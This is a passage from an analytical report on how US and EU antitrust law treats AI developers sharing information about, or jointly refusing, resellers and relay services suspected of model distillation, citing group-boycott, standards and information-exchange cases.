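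Article 101 also covers a "concerted practice", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official recently stressed this point when discussing pricing software. EU courts presume that a firm uses the sensitive information it receives from a competitor. A developer that received a competitor's list of suspect resellers and then refused them would therefore need to show that it had decided on its own evidence.

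### When American courts condemn a joint refusal outright

American courts call a joint refusal to deal a group boycott. In 1941 the Supreme Court ruled on one that resembles a joint campaign against distillation. The Fashion Originators' Guild, a dress makers' association, wanted to stop other manufacturers from copying its members' designs. Members refused to supply shops that sold copies, and the Guild fined members that supplied a shop it had "red-carded" for doing so. The Court held that the boycott was unlawful and would have been even if the copying were illegal.

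Courts condemn some agreements outright, without examining their effects, and weigh the harms and benefits of others under the "rule of reason". In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court explained which approach applies to a group boycott. A buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply shops had expelled a member, Pacific Stationery, without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The cooperative later said it had done so because Pacific failed to report a change of ownership. Pacific believed the real reason was that it also ran a wholesale business.

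The Court refused to condemn the expulsion outright. A challenger must first show that the group has market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete. It observed that the boycotts it had condemned outright usually involved dominant firms cutting a competitor off from necessary supplies or customers, with no plausible gain in efficiency. A year later it added that outright condemnation was generally reserved for cases in which firms with market power boycott suppliers or customers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

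If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed not to supply any reseller that also sold DeepSeek's models, they would fit that description closely. A court would be more likely to apply the rule of reason to an agreement to refuse resellers that had supplied relay services, because that agreement would target fraud. The developers' large combined market share would still count against them.

Under the rule of reason, the developers would need to show that the refusal benefited competition, for instance by making their services more reliable or letting them release strong models more widely. Showing that it made the public safer would not be enough. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful.

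### Four kinds of cooperation

No court has ruled on joint vetting of AI intermediaries, so the grades in this table are predictions from older cases.

| Cooperation | Legal risk | Main reason | What would reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing technical signs of abuse | Low | Concerns methods of attack, not commercial plans | Leaving out customers' names, prices and volumes |
| Publishing a voluntary standard | Low to moderate | Each developer can depart from it | Open drafting and acceptance of equivalent evidence |
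| Sharing names of suspected firms | High | Reveals customers and invites identical refusals | Recording only documented fraud, with no agreed response |
| Agreeing to refuse named firms | Very high | Removes the alternatives that competition provides | A legal order or a specific exemption |

Developers already share technical signs of distillation that breaks their terms. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies exchange this information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. OpenAI confirmed that it takes part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

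Cybersecurity firms have long shared such information. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies stated that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The statement covered technical information such as attack signatures, not prices, output, costs or customers. A description of near-identical prompts would count as technical information. A payment card number used by several banned accounts is harder to classify, because it is technical evidence that may also identify a customer.

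The companies also have a commercial motive, since cheap Chinese copies take customers from them. In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment specifically on the arrangement but said such cooperation was "certainly something that we monitor" (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026).

American courts have long tolerated voluntary private standards. *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) gives the example of *Eliason*, in which a refrigerator maker failed to overturn a standards body's rejection of its design. The maker had to show that the body had discriminated in favour of the maker's competitors, or that the body's conduct as a whole was clearly anticompetitive and unreasonable.

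Developers can still lose an antitrust case if firms use the process to exclude their competitors. In *Allied Tube*, makers of steel tubing for electrical wires packed a vote of the National Fire Protection Association to keep plastic tubing out of its code. Incumbent resellers could similarly vote to require an expensive security certificate that they already hold.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors set four conditions under which a joint standard will normally not restrict competition. Participation must be unrestricted, the procedure for adopting the standard must be transparent, compliance must be voluntary, and firms must have access to the standard on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If a standard fails one of these conditions, the developers would have to examine its effects on competition, but it is not automatically unlawful.

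Smaller developers, resellers and cloud platforms would need a real chance to help draft a vetting standard, and to see drafts early enough to object. Any reseller should be able to obtain the standard and have an assessor test the reseller against it for the same reasonable fee. Under such a standard, Anthropic could keep its strict ownership rule while OpenAI continued to serve some Chinese-owned companies.

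The safest standard would define terms and evidence and let each developer set its own limits. For example, it could specify how to count a 60% stake in a company that owns 60% of another, but not what percentage disqualifies an applicant. A reseller could then prepare the same ownership file for every developer, and developers would still compete over whom to admit.

The US Supreme Court reached opposite results in two old cases about sharing names. In 1914 it condemned associations of retail lumber dealers that had circulated lists of wholesalers who sold directly to consumers. The lists contained no instructions, but the Court inferred a boycott from their natural effect. In *Cement Manufacturers* (1925), it allowed cement makers to exchange information about building contractors who were ordering more cement than their contracts entitled them to. The makers could protect themselves from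 fraud as long as each decided for itself what to do.

A list of relay operators that use false identities resembles the cement makers' list, while a list of resellers that undercut official prices resembles the lumber dealers'. Relay services use false identities and also undercut official prices, so the developers would need to record the fraud and leave prices out.

The nearest European case is *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), which concerned a register through which Spanish lenders shared information about customers' debts. The European Court of Justice held that such a register does not, in principle, restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, lenders cannot identify one another from the data, and all lenders have access on equal terms. The frontier model market is probably too concentrated to meet the first condition. The second would also be difficult to meet, because there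 are so few developers that each could often guess whose customer an entry described. Developers should therefore limit any list to firms with documented misconduct and open it to smaller competitors.

Authorities would probably treat an agreement among developers to refuse intermediaries as a restriction by object under Article 101. The developers could try to justify it, but they would have to show that deciding separately on the same technical evidence would not work nearly as well.

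### The September lawsuit and the request for a waiver

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable, but they do not object to any company slowing down on its own (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The suit is not about resellers.

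The alleged agreement consists largely of public statements. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for companies in democratic countries to coordinate on safety standards and limits on AI progress. Leaders of the other three companies responded favourably the same day. If those statements were enough to prove an agreement, a developer that publicly urged competitors to drop a reseller would run a similar risk. It could avoid that risk by announcing its own decision without asking others to follow.

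Amodei acknowledged that some coordination was "legally challenging" and suggested that the US government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption to begin. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, called this "moat-digging" and suspected that regulation combined with an exemption would protect the companies from competitors. Neither the waiver nor the exemption would obviously cover a shared list of barred resellers.

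The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts in November about agreements to slow AI development. Most resisted a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned of "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". Another feared that courts would start weighing lost competition against whatever social goals were in fashion. Their answers apply well to vetting, where a developer's safety and commercial reasons are at least as hard to separate.

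US antitrust guidance on cooperation between competitors has been scarce. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines in December 2024. They asked for views on a replacement in February 2026 (ITIF, *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*, 2026), but had issued none by July, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. In August, Phelan, Folio and Worth (2026) reported in *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return* that the Justice Department had resumed giving companies its opinion on their plans.

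Developers could use that procedure now by submitting draft rules for sharing names. A favourable letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing for three times their losses. Existing American law reduces that exposure for some joint ventures and standards bodies that notify the government, but not for competitors that merely take part in a standards body. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore calls this protection partial.

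### Would a government order or an independent certifier help?

A developer does not make an agreement with its competitors by obeying a government order addressed to it. Lutnick's June letter about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 left Anthropic no choice about which customers to exclude. An official's encouragement gives much less antitrust protection than an order. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to support prices argued that federal officials knew of the scheme. The Supreme Court said that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain it.

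European law has a similar rule. In *Ladbroke* (1997), the European Court of Justice held that firms escape the ban only where national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or leaves no room for competition. An American order probably would not count. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so it would give them little protection in either the United States or Europe.

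The Defense Production Act of 1950 offers American developers firmer legal protection. Officials can sponsor a voluntary agreement between competitors for national defence, and firms acting within it have a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies. The Attorney General must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. That would be hard to establish before the developers had tried sharing technical signs alone.

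The government could also publish a list. American antitrust law generally lets competitors petition the government together, so developers could give officials their evidence about a relay operator and let them investigate. Each developer could then follow the published list without having to agree with the others on whom to bar. This would be slower than sharing names directly, which matters because relay operators can replace a shell company within days.

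An independent certifier would let an honest reseller prove its fitness once, rather than separately to each developer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body that they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reported that the body would set qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories. Certifying resellers is not among its reported tasks, though it could also write a standard for auditors of resellers.

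If developers agreed to make a certificate compulsory, the agreement could still break competition law even if the certifier were independent. A Dutch foundation certified crane-hire companies for safety and forbade them to hire cranes from uncertified firms. In 1997 an EU court upheld the Commission's finding that the ban broke competition law, partly because the scheme did not accept equivalent guarantees from other systems. Each developer should therefore decide for itself whether to require the certificate, and should accept comparable proof from resellers that lack it. The certifier should not be able to deny a company a certificate because of the other models that company sells.

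### A firm on the list by mistake

In February 1959 the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to cut their private wire connections to a Texas securities dealer and refused to explain why. The Supreme Court held in *Silver* (1963) that the Exchange had no defence under antitrust law, because it had given the dealer no notice, reasons or chance to reply. The Court later made clear in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* that a lack of such safeguards does not by itself make a joint refusal to deal unlawful. Giving resellers notice, reasons and a chance to reply would still be the best evidence that a shared list of suspect resellers was meant to prevent fraud.

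A developer should normally tell a firm what it is accused of before sharing its name with other developers. If fraud is under way, the developer could share the name first and hear the firm's response within days. Each entry on a shared list should give the company's registration number, since many companies have similar names, and should state whether the misconduct is confirmed or suspected. Entries should expire unless the developer renews them with current evidence.

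The firm also needs someone other than its accuser to hear its appeal. If the appeal succeeds, every developer that received the entry must receive the correction, including any that has already closed the firm's account. In the EU, a sole trader or a named director could use data protection law to request a copy of the entry and have errors corrected.

Developers that receive a name should do their own check. In the earlier screening example, a second check on fresh evidence cleared almost all the good firms that the first had refused and still caught most of the bad ones.
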